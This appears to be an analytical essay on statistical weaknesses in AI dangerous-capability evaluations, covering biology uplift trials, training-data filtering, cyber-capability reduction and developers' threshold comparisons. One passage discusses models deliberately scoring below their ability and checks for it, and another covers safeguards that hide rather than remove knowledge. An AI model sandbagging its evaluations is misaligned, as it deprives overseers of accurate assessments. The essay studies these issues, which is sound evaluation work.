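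Hong and colleagues designed a *superiority trial*, which can show that AI helps but can't show that it doesn't. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they observed without AI was much lower, and they calculate that at that rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point towards some benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The researchers also compared how many people in each group reached each of 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21. That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. A Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74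 to 2.62.

Suppose biosecurity officials had decided beforehand that doubling a novice's success rate would be unacceptable. The trial would not have shown that the models were safe, because the upper limit of 2.62 is above 2. The same result would have shown safety if the officials had been willing to accept any increase short of tripling. The researchers note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful, so nobody had a margin to apply.

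Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. If 6% of people complete the core tasks with or without AI, a trial would need about 400 participants per group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of putting the upper limit on the ratio between groups below 2. Even then, the result would apply only to the models and users in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

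### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also try to make a model weak in one domain on purpose. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. Their main comparison has three models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, one trained on all the data and two on filtered data. The stronger filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. The weaker filter used a second check to keep some harmless documents in the final stage.

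The unfiltered model shows roughly what the filtered models would have scored without the filter. But with only one such model, the comparison can't show how much scores vary between training runs that differ only by chance.

The researchers measured the loss with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, and they had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%, so a model could lose most of its relevant knowledge and still score nearly as well. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

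O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the loss was selective by testing 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as well as reading comprehension and common sense. They tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They found no decline in unrelated abilities.

This is another claim that a difference is absent, so it also needs a margin. The 53 subjects contain about 13,000 questions. If two models both score near 50%, the 90% interval for the difference extends about one point either side of the estimate, so equal scores would rule out a 2-point loss. The two harmless biology subjects have only 454 questions in total, and their interval extends about 5.5 points either side. Comparing answers question by question would narrow both intervals. Without that, a moderate loss of harmless biology knowledge could easily go undetected,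 and this is the kind of damage a biology filter is most likely to do.

The filtered models' weakness withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological weapons, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers caution that a stronger attack might still succeed. Their models were also small and much less capable than current ones, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model.

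### Lowering cyber ability, or not training it

ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 48.6% on UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The modified t-test comparing Opus 4.7 with the other three models gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.16, so these scores don't establish a deficit.

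Comparison with the previous version is more suggestive. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator thezvi concluded from Anthropic's system card that Opus 4.7 was about as good at cyber as Opus 4.6 but more capable overall. We would expect this pattern if the effort had worked, but also if ordinary training had improved other abilities more. Comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the effort would distinguish between the two explanations, as comparison with the unfiltered model does in *Deep Ignorance*.

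Anthropic left targeted cyber training out of Claude Opus 5, which it described as a general-purpose model whose cyber skills probably came from general gains in ability. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all its cyber evaluations. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, judged that Opus 5 was closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on the most dangerous tasks. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If general training raises cyber ability this much, a weakness that comes from omitting specialised training may last only until the next version.

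### Anthropic compares new models with its strongest one

Anthropic often supports its risk findings by comparing a new model with a stronger one it has already assessed. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk remained low because the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and safeguards were in place. Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to its system card, Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological tests.

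These are informal versions of a non-inferiority test with a single reference model. They avoid having to estimate a population from three of its members, but "modestly" has to mean less than a margin chosen in advance. The reference model also has to stay fixed. If each new model is allowed to score 5 points higher than the last, four releases can raise the score by 20 points without any of them failing the test. Medical statisticians call this *biocreep*.

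Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5 rests on specific weaknesses as well as on similarity. The company treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). It had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. This is better evidence than a similar average because it shows what the model would have to do better to become dangerous. An outsider would still want to know which weaknesses did improve, and how many would have to disappear before Anthropic changed its finding.

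Thresholds can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. The new thresholds may be better, but "below the threshold" means something different after the change.

Anthropic says that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its own finding on AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, had access for 10 business days and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic. METR describes the evaluation as preliminary and says it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

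### OpenAI compares its model with experts

For biology, OpenAI sets numerical thresholds, some of them based on human experts. It uses four tests to decide whether a model is "High", meaning it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The last column of the table counts every refusal by GPT-6 Astra as a correct answer.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
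|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | Consensus answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High. Three adjusted scores are above their thresholds, and only ProtocolQA's is below. That score is 45.4% on 108 questions, with a standard error of about 4.8 points, so its one-sided upper limit is about 53%. This limit is just under the 54% threshold, so the model is clearly below the threshold only if 54% is exact.

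That threshold is the 80th percentile of 19 experts' scores. At about 95% confidence, the 80th percentile for experts in general could lie anywhere between the 12th-lowest and the highest of those scores. TroubleshootingBench had only 12 experts. There is a 7% chance that all 12 would score below the true 80th percentile, so their scores can't provide a 95% upper limit for it.

The next level, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a dangerous new threat. The model was below the threshold on all four current tests for this level, and OpenAI concluded that it did not have to treat the model as Critical in biology. The size of the gap varied. On predicting whether modified viral shells would assemble, the model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, it scored 0.42 against 0.75, or 0.45 in a version trained not to refuse. OpenAI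 calls these thresholds preliminary and says setting them is difficult. For three of the four tests, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. A score above the threshold therefore shows that a model has the ability, but a score below it does not show that the model lacks it unless the evaluator can also put an upper limit on how much further the score could rise.

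OpenAI required less evidence to raise its level of concern in cyber. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and the later system card confirmed that it had. If OpenAI applied the same standard to biology, scores below four preliminary thresholds would not be enough to rule out the Critical level.

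### Other explanations for a low score

A model may have an ability and refuse to use it. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on the tacit knowledge test, or 38 correct answers out of 60, which is well below the 80% threshold. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct raises the total to 54, which implies 16 such responses. Leaving those 16 out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Evaluators can report the score with and without these responses counted as wrong, and a safety claim should rest on the higher score.

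Testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, trained to answer every request, shows more directly whether refusals explain a low score. OpenAI's helpful-only version scored about the same as the ordinary model on the coronavirus test and slightly lower on a test of protein function (0.35 compared with 0.40), so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores on those two tests.

Safeguards left on during testing can lower a model's score even when the model never visibly refuses. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cyber tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Someone testing the public version might therefore record Opus 4.8's score and attribute it to Opus 5.5. That score would not show what someone who stole Opus 5.5's weights could do with them. Evaluators can check which model produced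 each answer and repeat the test with the safeguards off.

*Weak elicitation* means that the test failed to bring out what the model can do. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, models had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If naming the right protein earns credit, picking at random would score 20%, so a score of zero suggests a problem with the model's strategy or the test and doesn't measure the model's ability in biology. Evaluators can check for such problems by reading transcripts and by giving the model better tools, more time and worked examples. If the score still rose with the last increase in effort, they haven't reached the model's limit.

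A model may also deliberately do worse than it can. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had a model check 1,000 transcripts for signs of this or of refusals.

Further training can help show whether a model's knowledge is missing or only hidden, but the choice of training text matters. If evaluators train a model on dangerous biology and its score rises, it may have learned the material during that training. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach little about biological weapons. They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Training on the Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, so that method had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores, as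 one would expect if they had never learned the material.

Even missing knowledge is only a partial safeguard, because a user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and let the models read a summary of the relevant paper before answering. Models trained on filtered data then did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, with or without filtering. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first trained the models further on texts about biological threats and then supplied the summaries.
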